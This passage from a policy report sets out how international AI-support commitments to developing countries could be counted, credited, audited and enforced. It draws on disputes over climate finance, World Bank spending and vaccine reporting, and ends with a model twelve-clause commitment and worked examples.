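| Development bank | $200 million | $80 million | $140 million | $16 million |
| Government | $200 million | 0 | $60 million | $1.2 million |
| Cloud company | $200 million | $60 million | $60 million | $3 million |
| Private bank | None | $60 million | None | 0 |
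| Total | $600 million | $200 million | $260 million | $20.2 million |

The OECD's approach removes most of the exaggeration. The government claims the $60 million loan it guaranteed. The development bank claims its own $80 million and the cloud company's $60 million, because it is the only public body that put money in. Together they claim $200 million. The total rises to $260 million only because the cloud company also reports its own investment.

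The last column uses the earlier valuation rules. The development bank's loan has a grant equivalent of $16 million. The guarantee has the same terms as in the earlier example, so the government gives away 2% of $60 million, or $1.2 million, in the first year. The company's investment does not count because it is commercial, but the company also gives local universities computing time that costs it $3 million to supply.

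The public record should list the data centre as a $200 million project that includes $20.2 million of support. The country may find the second figure absurdly low, but it will pay for most of the centre itself, through loan repayments and the company's fees.

### Giving each project a single record

Double claims are hard to spot because each organisation keeps its own records. Many aid providers already publish project data in a common format through the International Aid Transparency Initiative. Each project identifier begins with a code for the organisation that reports the project, so the bank and the government would list the data centre under different identifiers, and somebody would have to link the two entries to show that they describe the same project.

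An AI commitment should give each project one identifier that every participant must use. The recipient country is best placed to issue it because it is the only party involved in every project on its territory. An independent registrar could issue identifiers for regional projects and for governments that lack the staff. Recipients would also learn about projects that a provider had reported without telling them.

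Under that identifier, the record should list the project's full cost and each participant's contribution, including the recipient's. A government that provides land or cheap electricity for a data centre is paying for part of it, and the providers should not be able to claim that part. The registrar should reject any set of claims that adds up to more than the project's full cost, or to more than the support in it. If two providers cannot agree on how to divide an amount, neither should count it until they do, which would give them good reason to agree before signing the contract.

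Mobilised private money should be recorded once, should not count toward the target, and should not have its credit divided. Kowalzig and colleagues also leave private investment out of their climate total but count the gift element in grants and loans that helped attract it. In the example, the guarantee's $1.2 million counts, but the $60 million loan it backs does not.

The best argument for including private money is that most data centres will depend on it. Public bodies may make less effort to attract investors if they get no credit for it. A separate target for private investment would preserve some incentive to attract investors, provided that nobody added it to the target for support. It should cover only investment in projects where a public body put in money or took on risk. Otherwise a government that had advised a country on its data-centre regulations could claim credit for every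 data centre later built there.

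## Verifying delivery from pledge to use

A project record can name the right payers and divide the credit fairly but still describe support that never reached anyone. A data centre may open two years late, or local universities may never use the computing time that a cloud company reserved for them. Climate finance has no routine way to check whether support was delivered. Most of the official total consists of amounts that providers agreed to pay, and the best-known attempts to find out what they actually paid have come from campaigning organisations.

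Recipients usually receive less support than they were promised. In a hypothetical case, a government promises to buy a year's access to an AI teaching assistant for 100,000 teachers in another country.

| Stage | Teachers | Why the number fell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 100,000 | | Announcement |
| Obligation | 80,000 | Two provinces never signed | Contract |
| Disbursement | 60,000 | Some schools had no internet connection | Accounts switched on |
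| Uptake | 15,000 | Most teachers stopped after the first week | People using it each month |
| Outcome | 5,000 | The assistant worked badly in one of the two main languages | Lessons compared with those of similar teachers without it |

The government could truthfully publish any of these numbers, and 100,000 would make the best headline. The last number matters most to the education ministry when it decides whether to renew the contract. It is also the hardest to measure, because an outcome is a change caused by the support, and some teachers would have improved anyway.

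### The missing $343 billion

Some pledges are cancelled publicly, as when the United States cancelled its pledges to the Green Climate Fund. Losses after an agreement is signed are harder to see. In 2023 the anti-poverty group ONE tried to measure these losses for all public climate finance. Its *New Data Exposes $343 Billion Black Hole In Reported Climate Finance* reported that two-thirds of the commitments from 2013 to 2021 either had no recorded payment or had little to do with climate. The second group came to $115 billion, which leaves about $228 billion with no recorded payment if the groups do not overlap.

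Some countries received far less than providers had promised. Nigeria received 75% less, a shortfall of $4.5 billion, according to George's *Some $340 billion of pledged climate cash did not go where needed*, a Reuters report. That implies promises of about $6 billion and recorded payments of about $1.5 billion.

In *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* (2023), the ONE Campaign counted projects in full if climate was their principal objective and at 40% if it was a secondary one, a rate it calls "quite arbitrary". It used payments instead of commitments wherever it could. For the development banks, one OECD database had the climate share of each project and another had the payments, so the ONE Campaign had to match projects between the two and could not match all of them.

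The $343 billion is therefore a poor guide to how far donors fell short of the $100 billion goal. The OECD database that ONE started from includes the whole value of projects with a secondary climate aim, but most donors count only part of that value towards the goal, so some of the $115 billion was never in the official total. Some payments may also have been made but not recorded.

The OECD and the UN climate secretariat did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the analysis. A year later, the OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024) explained why its database gives higher figures for governments than its reports on the goal do. The note confirms that some governments report commitments to the UN, some report payments and some both, but it does not mention ONE or defend the missing payments.

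ONE's researchers have since produced a better estimate. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) matched each commitment with the payments made against it, using software that Britain's Ministry of Justice had built to link court and prison records. They then checked the matches against the development banks' own records.

| Climate finance from developed countries, 2024 | Amount |
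|---|---|
| Official total | $136.7 billion |
| Export credits and mobilised private finance, which have no payment records | −$35.1 billion |
| Public finance in the OECD's count but not in providers' project records | −$11.9 billion |
| Commitments in excess of the year's payments | −$29.2 billion |
| Traced to payments (after rounding) | $60.4 billion |

When the OECD and the Indian finance ministry clashed in 2015, neither had a figure for what all channels paid out in a single year. The $60.4 billion is close to such a figure, but it is better read as a minimum because four development banks publish no payments for individual projects. Including an estimate for them would raise the total to about $65 billion. Delay also accounts for $13 billion to $16 billion of the gap, because commitments have been growing and providers pay most of the money years after they sign.

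Rivera and colleagues also looked into the 50 largest commitments from 2013 to 2019 that had no linked payment, worth $9.2 billion:

- Providers had paid about a fifth of the money in full, under records with no link to the commitment.
- They had partly paid another 22%.
- Almost a fifth belonged to commitments that they had cancelled or that never took effect.
- Recipients had still not drawn most of a further 13% by the end of 2024.
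- For the rest, roughly a quarter, no record shows what happened.

These were the largest cases rather than a random sample, but they suggest that a good part of the money had arrived by 2023 and looked undelivered only because of bad record-keeping. A shared project identifier would fix much of the record-keeping problem.

Linked records can also expose false labels. South Korea is financing a $636 million toll-road tunnel to Indonesia's new capital. It reported the project to the OECD as climate adaptation, but its entry for the same tunnel in a public aid database lists no adaptation aim.

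### What the World Bank's projects spent

A payment record does not show what the money bought. The World Bank works out the climate share of each project before approving it but, according to Oxfam's *Climate Finance Unchecked* (2024), does not later calculate how much the project spent on climate.

Oxfam's *Unaccountable Accounting* (2022) estimates that the bank's reported climate finance could be off by as much as 40%. Oxfam tried to reconstruct the bank's total for its 2020 financial year, $17.2 billion, from public documents and could not confirm it to within $7 billion.

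Oxfam's 2024 study compared budgets with actual spending in more than 180 World Bank projects. ICIJ's *Oxfam says $41 billion of the World Bank's climate spending* (2024) reports that the two typically differed by 26% to 43%. Oxfam calculated that between $24 billion and $41 billion of the bank's $104 billion in climate finance was "effectively unaccounted for". A senior bank official replied that projects pay out 95% of their money on average, or 90% by Oxfam's method.

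Both could be right. Suppose two projects each have a budget of $10 million, and the first spends $13 million while the second spends $7 million. Each misses its budget by 30%, but together they spend the $20 million planned. If only the second project was for climate, the bank would report $10 million of climate finance and deliver $7 million. A high average payment rate therefore does not resolve Oxfam's complaint, but Oxfam's figures also do not show that climate projects received less than the bank reported.

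In February 2025 Oxfam toned down its claim, changing the headline of its press release *Up to $41 billion in World Bank climate finance* from "unaccounted for" to "not being properly tracked" and adding that it had never said money was missing. The World Bank was considering whether to publish the climate finance in each project when the project ends, according to its *Statement on Climate Finance Accounting* (2024). Publishing those figures would settle most of the argument, but only for finished projects.

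### Who checks climate finance now

David McNair of ONE exaggerated slightly when he told Reuters that there was "no kind of auditing or checking of what is reported". National auditors sometimes check their own government's figures, as they did in Britain, and expert teams review the reports that governments file under the Paris Agreement. These teams can ask questions and point out gaps, but the rules that governments adopted in 2018 forbid them to judge whether a country's support is adequate, and each government chooses its own accounting method. In practice, a reviewer can confirm that a government has explained its method, but not that a clinic received the money.

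The development banks have no duty to report under the Paris Agreement at all. They send their figures to the OECD instead.

The checks also come late. Under the Paris rules, data are published three to four years after the year in which the money was spent, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024*. These rules lengthened the delay because governments now report at the end of every second year instead of the start. Their official figures for 2025 are due in early 2029.

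The OECD asks governments for advance data so that it can publish sooner. It had to estimate one unnamed provider's direct support for 2023 and 2024. Even with advance data, it does not expect a total for 2025 before 2027. By the time a recipient discovers a shortfall, the ministers who were in office when the money was due may have left.

The same delay would be worse for AI, because the processors could be obsolete before anyone learned whether they had arrived. But AI support should be easier to monitor than flood defences. Companies already meter computing time and model use to bill customers, and they could publish quarterly totals for donated services.

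### When recipients gain from a high count

Recipients also have reasons to exaggerate when money depends on the numbers they report. In the early 2000s Gavi, the vaccine alliance, paid governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2008) compared governments' vaccination counts with household surveys. Survey teams ask families which vaccines each child has had, so their results do not depend on what clinics report. In 51 countries that received Gavi's payments, governments reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children. The surveys indicated 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 million to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but the survey figures would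 have justified about $150 million.

Surveys make mistakes as well, because parents forget and vaccination cards get lost. But even the top of the range is far below the official count. Some of the difference may come from honest mistakes. A clinic might count a child twice or include one who was too old, and people who benefit from a high count have little reason to look for such errors.

An obvious safeguard for AI commitments is to require provider and recipient to confirm each other's figures, but their agreement is more reliable evidence when their interests conflict, as a buyer's and a seller's do. In aid, the provider wants credit and the recipient wants the support to continue, so neither gains by reporting that most of the accounts are idle. Velasco and colleagues propose funding AI projects for about 12 months at first and releasing more money based on results. That would end funding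 for projects that fail, but it would also give recipients the same temptation that Gavi's payments did. The results need to come from a source that neither side controls, like the household surveys.

### Evidence for each kind of AI support

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI published a brief on AI capacity in November 2026. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, says that figures for computing power, models and training cover only part of a country's AI capacity. Countries also need expertise, relevant data, working institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems. The panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. People can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

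A country could therefore receive all the processor hours and subscriptions in its agreement and still be little better off. The panel notes that applications built for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits, so a small, well-chosen project may achieve more than a large delivery of computing power.

Counting inputs is still necessary, because people cannot benefit from a processor that never arrives. The evidence should show that the support arrived and that people could use it.

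| Support | Record from the provider | Independent check | What could still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and loans | Payment order | Recipient's bank receipt, then accounts of what it spent | Inflated invoices |
| Computing time | Log of processor hours | Recipient's own log, plus a sample of the results | Pointless programs that keep the processors busy |
| Model access | Version, usage limits and monthly users | Test questions sent through ordinary accounts | A version that gets worse after the test |
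| Training | List of people who finished | Skills test months later, set by someone else | Trainees who already had the skills |
| Dataset in a local language | The files | Native speakers review a random sample | Material copied from existing collections |

The receipt for money should come from the organisation that will do the work. If a government pays $5 million to a consultancy meant to pass on $4 million to a health ministry, the first transfer proves only that the consultancy has the money. At the end of the project, the ministry should report what it spent on the AI component, which is the step missing at the World Bank.

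Provider and recipient logs of computing time can differ without either being wrong. A university might reserve eight processors for a day but run a program on only two of them. The provider's log would show 192 processor hours and the university's 48. The provider's costs should be calculated from all 192 hours, because it had to set them aside, while the university's benefit depends on the 48 it used. If a difference has no such explanation, the lower number should count.

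A researcher who fears losing next year's allocation could also leave a useless program running. No log would reveal this, so the auditor should ask a few users what they produced, such as a trained model, a weather forecast or a draft paper.

The model name shown in a donated account is weak evidence of which model the recipient is getting, because a company can serve a smaller model under the same name. To check, an auditor can buy an ordinary subscription and send the same 500 questions through both accounts. If the paid version answers 80% correctly and the donated one 70%, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With so few questions, a two-point gap could easily be chance. The auditor can also measure the usage limit by sending requests until the service refuses them. Auditors should run these tests through ordinary recipients' accounts, at times the company cannot predict.

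Half the questions should be in the languages recipients speak. Native speakers should write them, because translated English questions may miss how people ask for help with a sick child or a failing crop. UNIN notes that test sets developed with native speakers let countries assess how systems perform in their own languages. Some questions should check whether the safety protections work. The questions have to stay secret and change regularly, or companies could train their models on them.

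A certificate issued on the last day of a training course shows that someone attended and perhaps learned something. A test six to twelve months later is better evidence, especially if it uses tasks from the person's job, but it still needs a comparison group. Suppose 2,000 civil servants apply for 1,000 places and the organisers choose by lottery. A year later, 600 of those who took the course pass the test, as do 350 of those who missed out. The course produced about 250 additional skilled people, rather than 600. A lottery is hard to justify when there are enough places for everyone, but the organisers can then train people in two waves and test the second group before it starts, as a comparison for the first.

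Cash and loans should count towards the commitment when the recipient gets the money, and computing time and model access should count when someone uses them. Providers will object, with some reason, that they can't make a university use its credits. The rule could also push them towards recipients that already have engineers, few of which are in the poorest countries. But counting unused credits would remove any reason to ask why nobody used them. Publishing the unused amount separately would show that the provider kept its side of the agreement. A provider that wants all its credits to count can pay for an engineer where the recipient lacks one, and the salary would count as well.

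Outcomes should be public, but providers should not earn credit for them. Farmers' harvests depend on rain, prices and roads as well as on the chatbot, and a provider that earned credit for good harvests would choose to serve the farmers most likely to have them.

### How many entries to check

Auditors can't test everything, so they have to choose a sample. Velasco and colleagues recommend random forensic audits for AI funds, which look for deliberate deception as well as accounting errors. A fairly small number of these audits can be enough to discover that something is wrong.

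If 5% of the entries in a register are false, each random check has a 95% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that 60 checks in a row all do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. In general, for n checks and a false share f:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The size of the register hardly matters. Sixty checks work almost as well on 100,000 entries as on 1,000.

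Small random checks are much better at detecting false entries than at estimating how common they are. An auditor who finds three false entries in 60 can conclude only that the true share is probably between 1% and 14%. Finding no false entries is also inconclusive. If 1% of entries are false, 60 checks will miss all of them more than half the time, and it would take 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

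Purely random selection also protects money poorly when a few projects are very large. Suppose a register lists 490 projects of $100,000 and ten of $20 million. The ten account for 80% of the money, but a random sample of 60 would have only a 12% chance of including any particular one of them. Checking all ten and drawing the other 50 at random would be better. If 5% of the small projects' entries are false, the chance of catching at least one drops only to 92%.

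Software can help auditors pick out suspicious cases. Rivera and colleagues used AI to read the descriptions of more than 300,000 climate projects and flag those with no stated climate aim, after testing the system on 5,200 adaptation projects that researchers had checked by hand. An auditor could screen every AI project this way at little cost. Some checks should still be random, though, because providers would soon learn which words avoid a flag.

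Whether audits deter false claims depends on the chance that each entry is checked. If an auditor randomly checks 60 of 300 entries, a false one has a 20% chance of selection. Suppose a provider claims $1 million of support it never gave. It has an 80% chance of keeping the credit, so its expected gain is $800,000. It also has a 20% chance that the auditor will strike out the claim and impose a penalty. For the provider to lose on average, 20% of the penalty must exceed $800,000, so the penalty must be more than $4 million, or four times the amount falsely claimed.

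| Chance of catching a false entry | Penalty needed, on top of losing the credit |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 times the gain |
| 20% | More than 4 times the gain |
| 10% | More than 9 times the gain |
| 5% | More than 19 times the gain |

These are the odds that the auditor both samples a false entry and recognises it as false. If the auditor recognises only half of the false entries in the sample, the 20% falls to 10% and the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain. Better evidence therefore allows milder penalties, which matters because governments are unlikely to sign an agreement with very harsh ones.

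The calculation assumes that a provider cares only about the average result. Ministers may fear a scandal far more than a deduction, or may expect to have left office before the audit. A fourfold penalty would also be unfair for an honest mistake, and could lead careful providers to report less. One solution is to let providers correct their own entries without penalty until the auditor announces the sample. The parties need to write whatever consequences they choose into the commitment itself.

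### Privacy, secrecy and the auditor's fee

Usage records can contain sensitive information. A nurse's questions to a medical chatbot may describe patients, and a ministry's may disclose an unannounced policy. The auditor rarely needs this content, because for most purposes it is enough to know how many people used the service each month and how much they used it. Even those numbers can identify someone in a clinic with three staff, so the published figures should combine small sites into groups of at least 20 users. To assess the service's quality, the auditor can send it test questions and interview users who consent.

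Companies keep some information secret, including their costs and how much of their capacity is idle. An auditor can inspect this information under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the result. If a company refuses such an audit, its support should count as zero, as a loan would if the lender withheld its terms. Some recipients will also refuse, for example because a defence ministry uses the same computers. They are entitled to, but the provider should not get credit for support that nobody may check.

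Verification costs little relative to a large commitment. If comparing two sets of logs costs $2,000 and a site visit costs another $20,000, 60 checks with 15 visits would cost $420,000, or 0.04% of a commitment worth $1 billion a year. For a single project the size of Rwanda's $7.5 million AI centre, the same programme would take almost 6% of the budget. Small providers should therefore share one audit programme. They should also be able to use the records they already keep for billing or for their own national auditors, so that a health ministry does not have to fill in a separate form for every donor.

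An auditor hired by a provider has a reason to be lenient, because it will want its contract renewed. Letting recipients choose the auditor would not solve the problem, since they may worry that a bad report will end their support. It would be safer for all providers to pay into a common fund in proportion to what they claim. A committee with equal numbers of providers and recipients, like the one that runs the ozone fund, could then appoint the auditor for a single fixed term. For an AI fund, Velasco and colleagues propose limiting any one contributor to 20% of the votes, protecting whistleblowers and setting rules on conflicts of interest. The auditor should not sell other services to the companies it checks, such as advice on filling in the register.

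The UN's scientific panel could advise on how to design the language tests, but it is not a substitute for an auditor. Its members serve in a personal capacity, which should help protect them from government pressure, but the panel's role is scientific, not regulatory (UN News, 2026).

Charities should also be able to repeat the checks. ONE and Oxfam get more attention when they find a large gap, and the World Bank looks better when the gap is small, so none of them is neutral. Outsiders could still test ONE's figures because it published its method and data. Oxfam could not reproduce the World Bank's total from what the bank had published. The AI register should therefore be public, except for personal data and genuine trade secrets.

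## A model commitment and a worked example

The rules for counting, valuing, crediting and checking AI support fit on about a page. Clauses 1 to 9 restate what the climate and vaccine disputes suggest. Clauses 10 to 12 cover what happens when the rules, politics or money change after signing.

1. Scope. Providers count only activities on a published list, and only the AI component of each project. If they cannot itemise that component, a project of up to $1 million counts at 10% of its budget and a larger one at zero.
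2. Unit. The commitment is a dollar amount for each year. Gifts of computing that last longer than a year also guarantee a minimum quantity.
3. Valuation. Grants count in full, loans at their grant equivalent and guarantees at the subsidy in the fee. A gift in kind counts at the provider's extra cost or at the market value of what recipients used, whichever is lower. Commercial investment and free public releases count as zero.
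4. Baseline. Before signing, each provider publishes its average AI support for the last three years with public figures, and governments do the same for total aid. A government's new support is the rise in its AI support or in its total aid, whichever is smaller. It reports the rest of the rise in AI support as reallocated.
5. Payers. An annex names every payer, its share, and the income level at which another country starts to pay.
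6. Attribution. The recipient gives each project one identifier. Providers' claims under it may not add up to more than the support in the project.
7. Reporting. Providers publish an entry for every project, including loan terms and any other target it counts towards. Money counts when the recipient gets it, and a service counts when someone uses it.
8. Audit. Providers and recipients jointly appoint an auditor, and all providers pay for it. It checks the largest projects and a random sample of the rest.
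9. Consequences. The auditor strikes out false claims and adds a penalty, at a rate the parties set in advance, to what the provider owes. Providers may correct their own entries freely until the auditor announces its sample.
10. Rule changes. A new rule applies from the following year. Providers recalculate earlier years under it, and the target changes in proportion.
11. Suspension. Support that a provider withdraws, or that a government blocks through export controls or security rules, counts as undelivered from the day it stops.
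12. Carry-over. A provider adds any shortfall, with interest, to what it owes the next year. It may carry forward an excess of up to 5% of its yearly commitment.

Governments have signed similar rules for food aid. In the United Nations' *Food Aid Convention, 1999*, eight members promised a combined 4.9 million tonnes of wheat or its equivalent each year, plus €130 million from the European Community. If a donor sent a blend of foods, only the eligible ingredients counted toward its commitment. A member that stated its commitment in money also had to guarantee a tonnage. Aid to the least developed countries counted only if it was a grant.

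### Changing the rules after signature

Suppose a provider counted $90 million of AI support last year and has a target of $120 million. The parties then add AI tutoring subscriptions to the list, and the provider reports $130 million under the new rule. It appears to have raised its support by 44% and beaten its target.

Under the new rule, though, last year's support would have been $117 million, so the real increase is 11%. The target has to rise by the same 30% as last year's figure, to $156 million, so the provider has missed it. Without that adjustment, the cheapest way for a provider to meet its target would be to persuade the other parties to lengthen the list.

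Recalculation should not change whether the provider met its target in earlier years. If it missed its target two years ago under the rules of the time, that year still counts as a miss, even if a more generous rule is adopted later. Some older projects will lack the details needed for recalculation, and the published series should then show a break in that year.

The parties will still need to change the rules as AI develops. Clause 10 lets them do so but removes the reward for counting more generously.

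### Support that a government blocks

AI support can stop for reasons that have little to do with budgets. Dennis and colleagues point out that export controls and similar policies in the leading AI states mostly restrict the spread of advanced chips and other AI resources. They also warn that a powerful provider could use benefit sharing to pressure a weaker country. Unless the accounting rules prevent it, a provider could threaten to cut off access and still report a full year of it.

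Some restrictions are justified. A government may have good reason to keep a model skilled at hacking from a recipient with poor security. Under clause 11, the record still shows that the university did not get the computing time, whether or not the reason was good.

Companies cannot export processors without a licence, so they should not face a penalty for obeying the law. They should be able to offer something else of equal value, such as a cash grant. The parties could go further and make the government that imposed the restriction responsible for covering the shortfall. That would make officials weigh the cost of a ban, but few governments would agree to this.

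If the recipient breaks a security condition in its agreement, for example by reselling donated chips, the support it has already used should still count. The provider should be free to offer the remainder to another country.

### Carrying shortfalls forward

When developed countries fell $16.7 billion short of the climate finance goal in 2020, the shortfall was not added to what they owed in 2021. Under the food treaty, a member that fell short had to explain why to the other members, and the unfulfilled amount was added to its commitment for the following year unless those members decided otherwise.

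Its successor, the Food Assistance Convention, keeps that rule. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 November 2012* (2012) adds an exception for "extraordinary circumstances" but does not specify who decides whether they apply. An AI commitment should omit that exception, because any government with a budget crisis at home will consider its circumstances extraordinary.

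Both treaties let a donor carry forward excess support from an unusually generous year, but only up to 5% of its commitment. This limit protects recipients who plan from year to year, because a country cannot pay its AI teachers in 2031 with support that a provider delivered in 2030.

Neither treaty charges interest on late payments. If a government borrows at 5%, postponing a $100 million payment for a year saves it about $5 million, in effect at the recipients' expense. The model text therefore adds interest, but it still cannot force a provider to pay. A provider that gave nothing for three years would begin the fourth owing more than four times its yearly share, and might well leave the agreement.

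### Running a $10 billion package through the rules

Suppose a government and several companies announce a $10 billion package of AI support for developing countries. It consists of $4 billion of data centres, $3 billion of government loans, $2 billion of cloud credits and $1 billion of grants. For simplicity, assume that all of it arrives within a year and is on the eligible list, and that none of the providers has given AI support before.

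The companies had bought the land for the data centres and applied for grid connections before talks began, so they would have built all of them anyway. Both the effort and the additional benefit are zero.

The $3 billion in loans has the same terms as the earlier example, 2% interest over 20 years. At the provider's discount rate of 5%, the grant element is 22.6%, or $678 million. The borrowers would otherwise pay 9%. At that discount rate, the grant element is 42.3%, so the subsidy is worth $1,269 million to them.

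As before, recipients use 40% of the credits, which comes to $800 million at list price. Other customers pay half the list price, so the benefit is $400 million. The companies spend 30% of that $400 million, or $120 million, to supply the service.

**Grants.** The government took $400 million of the $1 billion from health aid, so its sacrifice is the other $600 million. Recipients also gain $600 million overall, assuming a dollar of health aid was worth as much to them as a dollar of AI support.

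| Part of the package | Announced | Provider effort | Recipient benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $4,000 million | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | $3,000 million | $678 million | $1,269 million |
| Cloud credits | $2,000 million | $120 million | $400 million |
| New grants | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Grants moved from health | $400 million | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $10,000 million | $1,398 million | $2,269 million |

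The providers can count about $1.4 billion, and recipients are about $2.3 billion better off. Applying the baseline clause to the government's part gives the same result. The government's AI support rose by $1,678 million, counting loans at their grant equivalent, but its total aid rose by only $1,278 million. It therefore reports $1,278 million as new and the other $400 million as reallocated.

Several of the inputs are uncertain, so it helps to change them one at a time.

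| Change to the example | Provider effort | Recipient benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Borrowers would otherwise pay 7% | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| The provider's discount rate is 4% | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Recipients use all the credits | $1.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| The government would have cut the health aid anyway | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
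| The companies gave up a quarter of the data centres' cost to build them | $2.4 billion | At least $2.3 billion |

The last row matters most because what the companies had planned to build can change the result by $1 billion. An auditor with time for only one question should ask about those plans. The effort would come to only $3 billion even if recipients used every credit, the health aid would have ended anyway, and the data centres needed that concession.

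If the providers had promised $1.5 billion of new support for the year, they would be $102 million short. With 5% interest, they would owe an extra $107 million the year after.

### The finance ministry's objections

A finance ministry would probably object first to the scope clause, asking why outsiders should decide what its own spending is for. According to UNCTAD, the United States took this position on climate finance in 2022, when it told the UN that having many definitions from different actors was desirable. National programmes do differ, and a common list will fit some of them badly. But that is not a reason to drop the clause, because a government can publish any total it likes alongside the common one.

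The ministry would next complain about money, because aid in 2026 was due to be 24% lower than in 2023, by a Donor Tracker estimate that UNCTAD cites. It would therefore want to count the $400 million moved from health. In 2009 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, suggested a compromise for climate finance, in which up to a tenth of existing aid promises could count (Skounti and Erzini Vernoit, 2024, *Rebuilding Confidence and Trust after the $100 billion*). Governments never adopted this limit. It would be far too loose for AI, because a tenth of a $5 billion aid budget is $500 million, more than most governments are likely to promise. Reporting reallocated money on a separate line is safer.

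Parliaments also vote on budgets one year at a time, so a minister cannot guarantee that a shortfall will be paid later. The carry-over clause can therefore only record the shortfall as a published debt, which a new government may ignore with some damage to its reputation.

A clever ministry would accept the text and look for gaps. Two are worth closing:

- The discount rate depends on the provider's borrowing cost on the day it signs a loan. A ministry could wait for a day when interest rates were high. Half a percentage point would raise the grant equivalent of the $3 billion in loans from $678 million to $768 million. An average over the previous six months would remove most of that gain.
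- New support cannot exceed the rise in total aid. A ministry could therefore move $300 million of domestic research spending into its aid budget and make the same amount of reallocated money look new. The remedy is to add the same kind of spending to the baseline.

The penalties would meet the most resistance, because a treasury will be reluctant to agree to owe several times the value of a disputed claim based on the judgment of an auditor it cannot dismiss.

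### The company's objections

Even if markets are already sharing AI, as a company might argue, that is no reason for it to count toward its commitment what the market would have done anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. If AI reaches everyone quickly without help, a commitment is a waste of money, but that is a reason not to make one.

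Costs are easier to inflate. The company could add part of its research budget and head-office salaries to the cost of supplying the credits. In the example, it might claim $400 million instead of $120 million, but no more, because the market value of what recipients used is the upper limit. If it refused to show its costs, it would receive the default of 10% of that value, or $40 million, which is $80 million less than if it had reported the $120 million.

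The exception for purpose-built capacity is a bigger weakness. It lets a company count capacity at full cost if it promised that capacity to developing countries in writing before ordering it. A company planning $4 billion of data centres could make this promise for 5% of them and claim $200 million, even though it was going to build that capacity anyway. Only capacity beyond the company's earlier plans should count at full cost. Capacity within those plans should count hour by hour, at the value of any sales the company turned away.

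| Attack | Clause | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each government should define support for itself | Scope | The clause as written |
| Aid moved from health should count | Baseline | The clause as written, with reallocated aid on its own line |
| Parliament votes money every year | Carry-over | A published debt that nobody can enforce |
| Sign loans on a day with high interest rates | Valuation | The clause, with a six-month average |
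| Move domestic spending into the aid budget | Baseline | The clause, if the baseline changes too |
| Refuse multiplied penalties | Consequences | Possibly only the deduction of false claims |
| Add overheads to the cost of credits | Valuation | The clause as written |
| Promise capacity that was already planned | Valuation | The clause, limited to additional capacity |
| Announce $10 billion anyway | None | Nothing |

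A minister could still announce $10 billion at a summit under any wording of the commitment, but the wording can ensure that the accounts show $1.4 billion.

### Do strict rules drive providers away?

Governments may not sign the model commitment. Contributions to AI support are voluntary so far, and a government facing twelve demanding clauses could promise less, or nothing.

The best evidence on this comes from environmental treaties. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 200 of them to see which features were associated with more countries ratifying. Treaties with specific obligations attracted fewer countries, while those with assistance and dispute settlement procedures attracted more. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference.

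That is encouraging for the audit clause but worrying for the clause that names payers and shares. It also suggests adding a way to settle disputes, which the model text lacks. But governments that dislike inspection may have kept stricter inspection clauses out of treaties during negotiations, leaving only versions they could tolerate in the data. The study also counts countries, and assistance mainly attracts those that expect to receive it, whereas a few large payers matter more to an AI commitment than a hundred small ones.

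Food aid offers a direct comparison because donors replaced a strict treaty with a looser one. Since 2012, each party has set its own minimum commitment, which it can change every year. The Food Assistance Committee's *Press Release* (2025) says that all parties met or exceeded their commitments in 2024, as they did in 2021 and 2023. They may have been generous, but a target that every party routinely meets is a poor measure of effort. Clay (2012) asked in *What's the use of the 2012 Food Assistance Convention?* whether the new treaty let governments do what they would have done anyway.

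The looser terms did not bring in many more donors either. The treaty was open to 35 countries and the EU. Ten years later, 14 of them were parties, along with South Korea and Russia. Argentina and Norway, which had belonged to the stricter treaty, were not. This is weak evidence, because some EU countries may have felt covered by the EU's own membership, but it does not support the idea that vague promises attract more donors.

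Clay notes that food aid from members of the stricter treaty still fell to a 50-year low during the price spike of 2007–08, when hungry countries needed it most. A guaranteed quantity protects recipients only if it is close to what donors normally give.

Whether strict rules are worthwhile depends on how many providers leave and how much they gave. Suppose ten equal providers together give $1 billion of real support a year under loose rules, and each provider that stays under strict rules gives 30% more. If two leave, recipients still get $1.04 billion. If three leave, they get $910 million. If one provider had been giving half of the money and left, the total would fall to $650 million. The parties might therefore have to concede more to the largest provider than to the others, which is unfair but hard to avoid. Even loose rules would not guarantee that it stayed, since the United States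 abandoned a climate goal that had never assigned it a share.

A softer option is to drop the penalties and rely on embarrassment. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested something similar on 195 German students. In groups of five, they chose a joint target, announced what each would give, and then gave real money or kept it. In some groups, the members also graded each other's behaviour. Grading raised the targets and pledges but had much less effect on what people gave. Contributions were 19% higher when students knew they would be graded at the end, but this difference could be due to chance. Ministers may feel more shame than students because they answer to voters and newspapers, but a review without consequences could easily lead governments to promise more without paying more.

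A common formula also has some experimental support. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (2022) simulated climate talks with Model UN associations, whose members practise diplomacy. Its results suggest that negotiating one carbon price for everyone may bring more participation than letting each country choose its own pledge. Shares of national income resemble a common price in that a government arguing for a higher rate knows the others will have to pay it too.

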